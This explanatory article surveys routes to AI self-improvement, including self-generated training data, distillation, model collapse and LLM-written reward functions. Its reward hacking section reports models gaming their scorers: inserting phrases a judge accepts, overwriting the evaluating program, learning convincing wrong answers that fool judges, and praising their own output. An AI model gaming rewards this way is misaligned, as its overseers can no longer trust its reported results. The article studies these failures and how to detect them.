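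The bug-fixing model would probably fall in between. As it improves, more of its fixes pass, which gives the next version more to train on. With a fixed collection of bugs, this stops once the model can fix them all. To keep improving, the model would need harder bugs and tests good enough to check its fixes. If it could produce both, and got better at producing them each round, the improvement would be recursive.

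Writing kernels can also form a recursive loop. If a model writes a faster kernel and the developer uses the time saved to train a stronger successor, that successor may write an even faster kernel. The loop ends if the developer uses the time to serve more customers instead, even though the speed-up is the same.

### The routes on two axes

Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers by what a system improves and by how closed the loop is. Of these, 393 papers are about improving a system's behaviour after deployment, 340 about improving its weights through training, 318 about improving the evaluator that defines "better" and 139 about improving the research process. The other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. These numbers partly reflect how the team searched, since it added 379 papers in areas its original search had missed.

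The second axis has three positions. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal guides improvement while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the published work has a human on the loop, so the table notes what would move each route closer to a closed loop.

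| Route | What it improves | Usual automatic signal | What would close the loop further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data generated by the model | Weights, through training | A verifier's decision on each answer | The model also poses the problems |
| Distillation | Weights, through training | Similarity to the teacher's output | The model acts as its own teacher |
| Reward functions | The evaluator | Performance of a model trained with the reward | The evaluator changes along with the model |
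| Training environments | Weights and the evaluator | A student's results on separate tasks | The model also writes the separate tasks |
| Scaffolds | Behaviour after deployment | Score on a fixed benchmark | The agent also revises the benchmark |
| Kernels and training code | The research process | Correct outputs and running time | New code goes into use without review |

Neither axis measures narrowness. Chen and colleagues put AlphaEvolve's program search in the same category, the research process, as agents that write entire scientific papers, although only the program search has an automatic score for its results. A fully closed loop that optimises kernels could still be narrow, while a model that proposes research questions for a person to approve would be using general research ability. Both axes also take the objective as given, a limitation the survey acknowledges.

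Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential combination to be a closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator, because it leaves no fixed outside standard. They find few closed loops of any kind, though published papers may not cover the ones that AI companies run internally.

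## Training data generated by the model, and distillation

The bug-fixing model can generate training data for its successor by trying to fix each bug several times, with enough randomness that the fixes differ. The unit tests serve as the verifier, showing which fixes work. A training program then fine-tunes the model on those fixes, and the new model tries the bugs again.

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output. What it learns is which of its attempts worked, and that information comes from the verifier. If the model fixes a particular bug 20% of the time, it usually fails when it gets one attempt. The chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is much higher:

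1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

Fine-tuning on the successes makes similar fixes more likely, so the next model may need only one or two attempts. If the model fixes a bug 1% of the time, it has an 8% chance of fixing it at least once in eight attempts, so most such bugs contribute nothing to the first round. They may contribute later if training on easier bugs raises the model's success rate on them.

An early version of this loop, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), taught a language model to reason in words before answering. The team had thousands of questions with known answers but very few examples of written-out reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ten worked examples and asked it to reason through each question. A program kept the reasoning whenever it ended in the right answer, and the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the reasoning it kept. Each round of training started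 again from the original GPT-J but used data written by the latest model.

The loop eventually stopped helping the model solve new problems, because a problem that the model always fails produces no training data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the right answer to each problem it had failed and asking for reasoning that led to that answer. They then deleted the hint, so the example looked as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

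On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only the worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. The basic loop reached 68.8%, and the loop with hints reached 72.5%. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. The method gained fewer points where the model started out weak. On a set of school mathematics problems, it reached 10.7%, against 5.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The method did not work with GPT-2, an older model, even on arithmetic.

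### When the verifier makes mistakes

The verifier in STaR checked only the final answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a guess is right about one time in five whatever the reasoning, and some bad reasoning got into the training data. When the researchers made the model's attempts more random to collect more successes, they also got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

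A made-up example shows when such errors matter most. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem:

- At a success rate of 20%, the model produces 200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 40 of the wrong ones, so 200 of the 240 accepted answers are right, or 83%.
- At a success rate of 1%, the model produces 10 correct answers and 990 wrong ones. The verifier accepts about 50 of the wrong ones, so only 10 of about 60 accepted answers are right, or 17%.

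In general, if p is the success rate and e is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts:

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × e)

Making more attempts does not fix this. At a success rate of 1%, the model needs about 180 attempts to have an 83% chance of at least one success, compared with eight attempts on the easier problem. The verifier would also accept about nine wrong answers from those 180 attempts.

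A better verifier does solve this problem. Cutting e from 5% to 0.2% would bring the share of right answers back to 83%. A second check with the same 5% error rate would do almost as well if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In practice, two sets of unit tests may well miss the same error, especially if the same model wrote both. With a proof checker, e is practically zero, so even one success in a million attempts gives clean data, and the main limit is computing power.

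The quality of the verifier therefore limits what a model can learn from hard problems, which it must learn from to keep improving.

### Models that set their own problems

A model eventually stops learning from a fixed set of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write the problems and solve them. In each problem, the model has to predict the output of a short Python program, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples. Ordinary software runs each proposed program to get the true output, and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs.

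The model gets no reward for writing a problem that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves once in eight attempts gets 0.875. This pushes the model toward problems it can only just solve, where a weak verifier would do the most damage. Running the program is a very good check, so the damage here should be small.

The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, and one example program that returned its input. The model's average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 48.6 after reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems that people had selected. All the practice was on code, but most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, compared with a rise from 56.6 to 61.6 in programming.

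Zhao and colleagues found that larger versions of the model gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-selected problems. The gain seems to depend heavily on what the starting model already knows, so results from small models may understate what a leading company could get from the same loop. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. All these models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

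Python can't check the answer to a word problem unless someone has already worked out the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the outside check with a vote. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is:

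1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them agree. The Challenger also loses reward for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. Of 8,000 questions per round, the Solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers agree.

The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round, then to 48.4 and 49.1 in the next two, before falling to 46.5 in the fourth. A version with 0.6 billion weights peaked in the first round, so greater size delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

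The abstract also claims a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning benchmarks, but results on the *R-Zero* project page show that this average includes mathematics. On the three general benchmarks alone, the reported gain is 4.81 points. Nearly all of that gain disappeared without the filter that discarded questions that were too easy or on which the Solver's answers disagreed too much.

Huang and colleagues checked the majority votes on 200 sampled questions from each of the first three rounds against GPT-4o's answers, treating these as correct. The votes matched GPT-4o's answers on 79% of the questions from the first round, 69% from the second and 63% from the third. The verifier became less accurate as the questions became harder, which is worse than in the example above, where the verifier's error rate stayed fixed.

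This decline may be unavoidable when a model's own opinion provides the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself, and showed that they all sharpen its existing preferences. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and a particular wrong answer 35% of the time. Rewarding the majority answer then pushes the right answer toward certainty. If the percentages are reversed, the wrong answer becomes more certain instead, and the model loses an ability it had.

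In their experiments, every method of this kind improved the model at first and damaged it later. The timing of the collapse depended much more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training on small, specialised sets of problems avoided the collapse. He and colleagues also tried rewards based on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. The model kept improving without the same collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary.

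Several successors to these systems try to fix one of their weaknesses. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects the question writer and the question answerer to an outside search system, so that answers do not depend only on what the model remembers. As the answerer improves, the writer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it toward questions that need more search steps. *Agent0* also trains two copies of a model against each other and gives them tools, which brings the generated tasks closer to full training environments.

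*R-Diverse*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes R-Zero's fading gains to questions that look different but repeat the same patterns. R-Zero penalises similar questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to an old pattern in a later round. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver, and *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where there may be no single answer to vote on. A judge could extend the loop to many more subjects. But a judge that comes from the same model as the Solver may make the same mistakes.

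In both Absolute Zero and R-Zero, people chose the subject, wrote the reward function and designed the loop. The model only had to write and solve problems, so it did not need general research ability to improve. But the gains were modest, and most of R-Zero's came in the first round.

### Models that write their own study material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a language model to write notes for its own fine-tuning. The model reads a passage from SQuAD, a collection of texts with questions about them, and writes several sets of notes, each made up of statements that follow from the passage. For each set, a training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the notes, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model then trains on the notes that produced the copy with the best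 answers.

The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after each kind of training. The model trained on a single passage in one test and on 200 passages together in the other.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
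| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of training on 50 passages, the model generated slightly better training data for itself than GPT-4.1, a much larger model, had generated for it. The advantage was bigger with 200 passages. Further rounds added little, probably because the model's output had converged on a style that broke passages into simple facts.

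In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It decided which variations of the examples to practise on, for how long and at what learning rate. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its plans led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. A plan designed by people worked every time. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the model could solve them with the right training.

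SEAL directly tests how well a model writes training data, but the test is slow. Each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to score because a copy of the model has to train on it, so scoring 250 sets one after another takes two to three hours. SEAL also relies on questions and answers that someone has already written for each passage. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn a series of passages one at a time, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

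*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL with a newer model, notes that a system could in principle update itself with any code, including code that changes its scaffold. In both studies, however, the model could choose only the training data and settings, and people had fixed the procedure that applied them.

### Distillation

In distillation, training reduces a loss that compares the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's:

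L = −Σₜ Σᵥ qₜ(v) × log pₜ(v)

Here t runs over the positions in the text and v over the possible tokens, qₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and pₜ(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss at that position is 0.887, using natural logarithms. It would fall to its minimum, 0.802, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

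A company that sells access to a model may provide only the text it generates. In that case q is 1 for the token that the teacher generated and 0 for every other token, and the formula becomes the loss for ordinary fine-tuning. The student then gets no information about the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the other tokens.

The loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, including its mistakes and perhaps also traits unrelated to the task. The loss does not reward the student for surpassing the teacher. How much distillation can improve a model therefore depends on where the teacher comes from.

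A stronger teacher can produce large, quick gains. In the SEAL comparison, notes from GPT-4.1 raised the smaller model's score by 12.8 points compared with training on the passage alone. The student stops improving as it approaches the teacher's level, so distillation from a stronger model mostly helps other developers catch up with the leading company.

Two equally strong models can also learn from each other if they have different strengths. Suppose each solves 60 out of 100 problems, and 40 of those are the same, so together they solve 80. A student trained on the correct answers from both, as selected by a verifier, could then solve all 80. If both models learned the same 80, neither would have much left to learn from the other.

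A model can also be its own teacher if it gets more time to reason, search or try repeatedly, as in the bug-fixing loop. Only this kind of distillation can in principle repeat without an outside teacher, because the teacher improves whenever the student does.

Suppose a round of training raises the bug-fixing model's success rate on ordinary bugs from 20% to 60%, and on harder ones from 1% to 5%. Eight attempts at a harder bug now have a 34% chance of at least one success, up from 8%. The model therefore has more than four times as many solved harder bugs to learn from in the next round.

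Something like this happened when GPT-J learned addition with STaR. Without hints, it did badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds of STaR, it got 89.5% of sums right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration from expert iteration, an earlier method in which a fast apprentice learns from a slow expert and the improved apprentice then replaces the expert. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, used a similar cycle of search and training to become superhuman at chess and Go.

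Chess has a perfect verifier, because the rules determine who has won, and an improving opponent keeps making the games harder. Language models usually have neither. If a search finds nothing better than the model's first answer, or the verifier doesn't score a better answer higher, the teacher is no stronger than the student and repeating the process doesn't improve the model.

### Model collapse

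Training on generated text can also make models worse, as Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 for models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output. Researchers call this effect model collapse. Rare material tends to disappear from the models' output first.

Rare material can disappear by chance alone when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose one example in 1,000 is about a rare programming language, and each model writes 1,000 examples for the next in the same proportions as its own training data. There is about a 37% chance that the first model writes no examples of the rare language, in which case the language is missing from all later training sets. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. If a tenth of every training set came from the original human text, the language could return after disappearing.

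Developers can also keep their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse in this way when each generation trained on the original data plus everything earlier generations had generated. Checking generated data before training on it also helps, because a verifier adds information the model did not have. But a verifier that checks answers one at a time will not detect that they have all become alike, which is the problem R-Diverse describes.

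In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) ran a longer loop than most. A model with 7 billion weights wrote code to free up storage space in a simulated computer network, and the team trained each new version on the attempts that had worked. For every 4,500 examples from the model, they added 500 from an older collection of human-written questions and answers. In one series, they trained each version on all the data so far. In separate tests, the first version freed an average of 5.2 gigabytes per run, the second 18.1 and the thirteenth 25.6.

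The series did not collapse, although more than half of the gain came from the first round of training and later progress was slow and uneven. Dodgson and colleagues included human-written data in all their series, so their results can't show how much that data helped.

Huang and colleagues tested human data more directly by taking the 4-billion-weight model from each round of R-Zero and training it further on mathematics problems with human labels. The model scored 49.0 with the human data alone, 51.3 after two rounds of R-Zero and the human data, and 49.6 after three rounds and the human data. An 8-billion-weight model kept improving through all three rounds, from 53.2 with human data alone to 56.8. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone, but not as well as training on the generated data first.

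As of 2026, the evidence supports only a limited version of the worry about collapse. A loop gets worse if it replaces its data with unchecked output or relies for too long on the model's own votes. Keeping old data and using an outside check seem to prevent the worst of this, at least in small models and over about a dozen rounds. Collapse is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the route. Slowing gains are a stronger reason for doubt, since a stable loop can still stop producing much improvement.

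### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do. This matters because a loop that only improves reliability would eventually run out of abilities to make reliable.

The usual test gives a model many attempts and counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. Given 256 attempts, the original model would solve the problem at least once more than 99% of the time, so it already had the ability, even though comparing single attempts would suggest that training created it.

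Yue and colleagues used this test in 2025 to argue that current methods mostly improve reliability. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Training seemed to have concentrated the models on methods that usually worked, so they tried fewer of the unusual methods that occasionally succeeded. A team at Nvidia replied the same year by training a model for longer on a wider range of tasks. The team reported that this model could solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts the original made.

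Some of the original model's successes on this test may be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a model that makes hundreds of attempts has a fair chance of guessing it. Lucky guesses are less likely in code, where the whole program has to work.

The analysis by He et al. helps explain why experiments disagree. When the reward comes from the model's own confidence or votes, training can only strengthen preferences the model already has. An outside verifier can reward an answer to which the model assigned a low probability, so training can go beyond those preferences. The model still has to produce that answer at least once, unless it gets a hint or learns from a stronger teacher.

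For the first kind of reward, there is a strong case that training only improves reliability. For rewards from outside verifiers, the question remains open in 2026, and the answer probably depends on how long the training lasts, how varied the tasks are and whether the model can combine old skills in new ways. GPT-J's addition experiment is a simple example of such a combination. After training only on shorter sums, the model solved many with nine or ten digits.

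For long tasks, the distinction also matters less than it appears to. Suppose a piece of engineering work takes 50 steps, all of which have to be right, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete about one attempt in 70,000. If training raises its reliability on each step to 99%, it will complete about 60% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step. A developer who tested the first model would have correctly concluded that it could not do the work. Much of AI engineering consists of long tasks like this, so a loop that only improved reliability could still produce a much more capable successor.

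## Reward functions written by language models

A reward function scores every attempt in a training run, so its strengths and mistakes affect every later step. A model that could write good reward functions could therefore improve its successor a lot.

Reward functions are hard to write, though. If the bug-fixing model is rewarded only for passing every test, it learns nothing from bugs that it never fixes. Rewarding the share of tests that pass can give it a higher score for doing nothing than for making progress. If 48 of a project's 50 tests already passed, the model gets 0.96 for leaving the code alone. If it fixes the bug but breaks five other tests, it gets only 0.90, even though it may be close to a good fix.

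A sparse reward is given only for completing a task, while a shaped reward is also given for partial progress. Robots usually need shaped rewards, because a robot moving at random may never open a cabinet. Designers add terms for reaching the handle, gripping it and pulling, then decide how much each should count. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

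### Eureka

Eureka, a system from Nvidia and several universities, automates this trial and error for simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward function.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python programs.
3. A standard reinforcement learning program trains a robot controller with each candidate, and a fitness function written by people measures how well each controller does the task.
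4. Software summarises the best candidate's training run in text, listing the fitness score and the value of each part of the reward at several points.
5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revisions of the best candidate.

Eureka repeated this for five rounds in each of five separate runs, so it could try 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 reward functions for each task. The summary helps GPT-4 make specific changes, such as rescaling or replacing a part of the reward that hardly varies during training. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

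The tests covered 29 tasks and 10 types of robot. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results describe Eureka as matching or exceeding the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which makes 24 of 29. For the nine tasks, the normalised score was:

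(Eureka's result − result with the sparse reward) ÷ |expert's result − result with the sparse reward|

A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the expert. If the expert's reward was barely better than the sparse one, even a small gain over the sparse reward produces a large score, so a few tasks could account for much of the average score.

People had tuned the training settings to suit the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage in the comparison. But Eureka could also choose among hundreds of candidates with the same fitness function that determined the final result, while the experts had no automated search of this kind.

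Eureka's best rewards often had little in common with those written by experts, especially on harder tasks. Eureka also improved on human-written rewards, good or bad, when given them as a starting point. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. Researchers also used Eureka's rewards to train a simulated hand to spin a pen for many cycles, though only after splitting the task into two stages.

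People supplied the simulator, the task description, the training program and the fitness function. The fitness function mattered most, because Eureka used it to determine which candidate reward functions were better.

### Success by the wrong method

A fitness function may not capture everything people want. When Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness function for a running robot with written human comments, the robot ran a little more slowly, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred its gait.

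*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) made such comments part of the normal procedure. GPT-4 writes a reward function from a goal and a compact description of the environment. After training, a person watches a video of the robot and says what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the reward function. On a block-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% in the best case.

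Even without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as expert ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Such comparisons need care because one of the better results, on a door-opening task, came from a reward that left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This made the task easier to learn. People also supplied more for Text2Reward than for Eureka. According to *DrS* (2024), Text2Reward assumes access to the task's source code and a pool of example reward functions.

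The Reward Design Agent replaces the person watching the video with a model. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 break each instruction into steps, watch videos of the trained robot, score each step and revise the reward. They compared the agent with Eureka, using the same model and computing budget for both, on 12 tabletop tasks and four harder tasks for a humanoid robot. Alignment in the table is GPT-4.1's rating of how closely the robot followed the instruction.

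| Reward design | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Eureka completed more of the humanoid tasks than expert rewards, which succeeded on less than a tenth of attempts, but it often did so in the wrong way. When the instruction was to push a package to a target while staying in contact with it, Eureka's robot threw the package. The fitness function only measured where the package ended up, so Eureka got no signal that throwing it was a mistake.

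Most of the improvement in alignment came from watching the videos. In a test on two tasks, adding this step to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so the model that rated alignment may miss some of the same faults as the model that designed the rewards.

### Rewards for training language models

Language models can supply rewards for other language models by writing unit tests, judging answers directly, or writing a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to a particular question. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained is also the judge.

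Generated tests are closest to Eureka because they are programs. Tests written by GPT-4.1, for example, helped select training data for Olmo 3. But tests are easy to get wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an attempt to have models write extra tests for software projects whose existing tests accepted wrong fixes. About 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

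Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no single right answer. In the simplest version, a judge decides which criteria an answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

If a medical question has criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that meets the first and third scores 1.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.65.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria from doctors:

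| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model wrote rubrics about as well as people did, provided it had a good answer to work from. In another experiment, training with rubrics also produced scores on multiple-choice science questions that were up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training with direct ratings. The grader's preferences are a less plausible explanation for that result, because the questions have fixed answers.

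Self-rewarding models can do well before they collapse, as in the experiments by He and colleagues. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model that rewarded itself for consistent answers initially kept up with one trained on correct answers. *RLSR* (2025) describes a model that judged its own solutions to a number puzzle. People had to redesign the instructions repeatedly to reduce wrong approvals, and the judge's rewards could still drift from the true ones.

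Eureka's success therefore extends only partly to language models. Models can write useful rewards for other language models, but none of these experiments included a search like Eureka's, with hundreds of training runs and a trusted final score. Simulated robots are cheap to train, but language models can be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, 400 trials would cost about $154,000 if each took a day on eight chips, or about $134 million if each took a week on 1,000 chips. A company could try the rewards on small models first, but a larger model might find flaws that the small ones missed.

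### How reward hacking arises

Reward hacking can take hold only if the reward is wrong somewhere and the model comes across the error often enough to learn from it. Suppose a judge accepts any bug fix described as "fully verified". The model makes eight attempts at a bug it can't fix, and one happens to include that phrase. Under group relative policy optimisation, this attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. Training then makes the phrase more likely, and soon nearly all attempts may include it.

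Random errors don't build up like this, because they reward different behaviour each time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, yet the model's mathematics score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. An error that keeps rewarding the same behaviour can ruin training even if it is rare at the start. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

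A model can also interfere with its scorer. In one study in the review, a small model that could overwrite the program that evaluated it eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. But flawed rewards don't always do damage. In another study, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by about eight points while accuracy on separate tests barely changed.

The problem is harder to detect when the writer or judge of the reward tends to miss the same things as the learner. If a model fails to handle leap years when it fixes a calendar program, it may also leave them out of the tests it writes. The wrong fix then passes, and training reinforces the mistake.

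Zhou (2026) measured this effect in a single-author preprint, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A model with 4 billion weights answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model accepted | 72% | 94% |
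| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the model accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that judges from three model families all accepted | 44% | 55% |

The model had learned to make more convincing mistakes, which also fooled judges from other companies. When the model trained on correct answers instead of its own verdicts, the judge did not become more lenient and accuracy rose by about three points.

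Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model has less room to cheat. When the model could reason normally, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. This is only slightly reassuring for self-improvement, because a model needs to learn from problems it usually gets wrong.

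The effect also occurs without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and choose the one it judged best. As the number of candidates grew, the model became much more confident in the chosen programs, but their true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Hidden tests and independent scorers

Hidden tests are the most direct way to detect reward hacking. Developers hold back some tests for each bug, and if the reward rises while the hidden results stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the reward. But the hidden tests have to cover what the visible ones miss, which is unlikely if the same model wrote both. If developers keep choosing the version that does best on the hidden tests, they will also start to favor versions that exploit flaws in those tests.

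Training can also include trusted answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), including correct answers for as few as 1% of the questions prevented a similar collapse in a model that trained on its own evaluations. This only helps if someone can supply correct answers to a representative sample of the questions.

Another approach is to use a scorer from a different developer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the difference between the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that is always too generous adds a constant amount to this difference, so a growing difference is a better sign of hacking than a large one. Different judges can still share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together were worth only about two independent votes.

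Zhou found that simply requiring the judge to write its own answer before assessing the one it was shown worked much better than adding judges. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told only to recompute the answer. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem, and writing an answer first made the smallest judge worse in the coding test. The method therefore helps least with problems at the limit of a model's ability.

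A better judge can reduce false credit, but it can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

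But even with the stronger judge, the medical answers were worse overall after training. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including things, so training rewarded the model for including more.

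This casts some doubt on the earlier rubric results. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both during training and in the final HealthBench grading. Their gains on multiple-choice questions suggest that some of the improvement was real, but the HealthBench figures may overstate it.

Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which the combination did better than either alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates environments for agents, was trained with this combination after it had learned to raise its scores by praising its own output. The automatic checks give no credit for praise, but they cover only what a program can verify.

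### How much research ability this requires

Eureka needed little research ability because it relied on repeated trials rather than insight. GPT-4 only had to write enough plausible reward functions for some to succeed, without predicting which ones would. Even GPT-3.5, a weaker model, matched or exceeded the experts on most tasks in one set of nine. In tests of the Reward Design Agent on two tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased the success rate from 0.20 to 1.00.

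When the fitness function is trusted and enough trials can be run, writing rewards therefore meets all three conditions for a narrow route: a set objective, a machine-computed score and a known procedure. Without a trusted score, someone has to notice that the robot is throwing the package, or that longer medical answers have become less accurate, and work out what is missing from the reward. A model can do some of this, as the Reward Design Agent did with videos. But deciding what to look for, and whether to believe the judge, requires much more of a researcher's judgement.

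Many AI engineering tasks have usable scores, including fixing bugs and speeding up code. A model could write shaped rewards for these tasks and test them by training small successors, while people supplied only the hidden tests. A model that failed a test of general research ability might still be able to do this. But the rewards that models have written for other language models have so far produced only modest gains, and the experiments described here don't show that a model trained with such rewards becomes better at writing the next ones.

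## Training environments written by language models

Training an agent requires an environment where it can attempt tasks, as well as a reward function to score the attempts. For a model learning to handle an online shop's customer service, the environment might start with a database of customers, products and orders. The model gets tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, and a task such as returning one jacket from a particular order. The reward function then checks whether the database shows the correct return and refund.

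Each tool call can change the database, so a mistake early in a rollout affects everything that follows. Reinforcement learning also needs thousands of rollouts, each from a fresh copy of the starting state.

Real shops and banks won't let models practise on their live services. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, that such practice is also expensive, risky and impossible to repeat exactly. Building replicas by hand takes a lot of work and covers few situations. τ²-bench, a well-known customer service benchmark, has only three environments. Hand-built environments also have a fixed difficulty, so they stop being useful once the model masters them, as Deshpande (2026) argues in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* on behalf of Patronus AI, a company that works on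 such simulations.

An environment consists of text and code, so a language model can write one.

### Agent World Model

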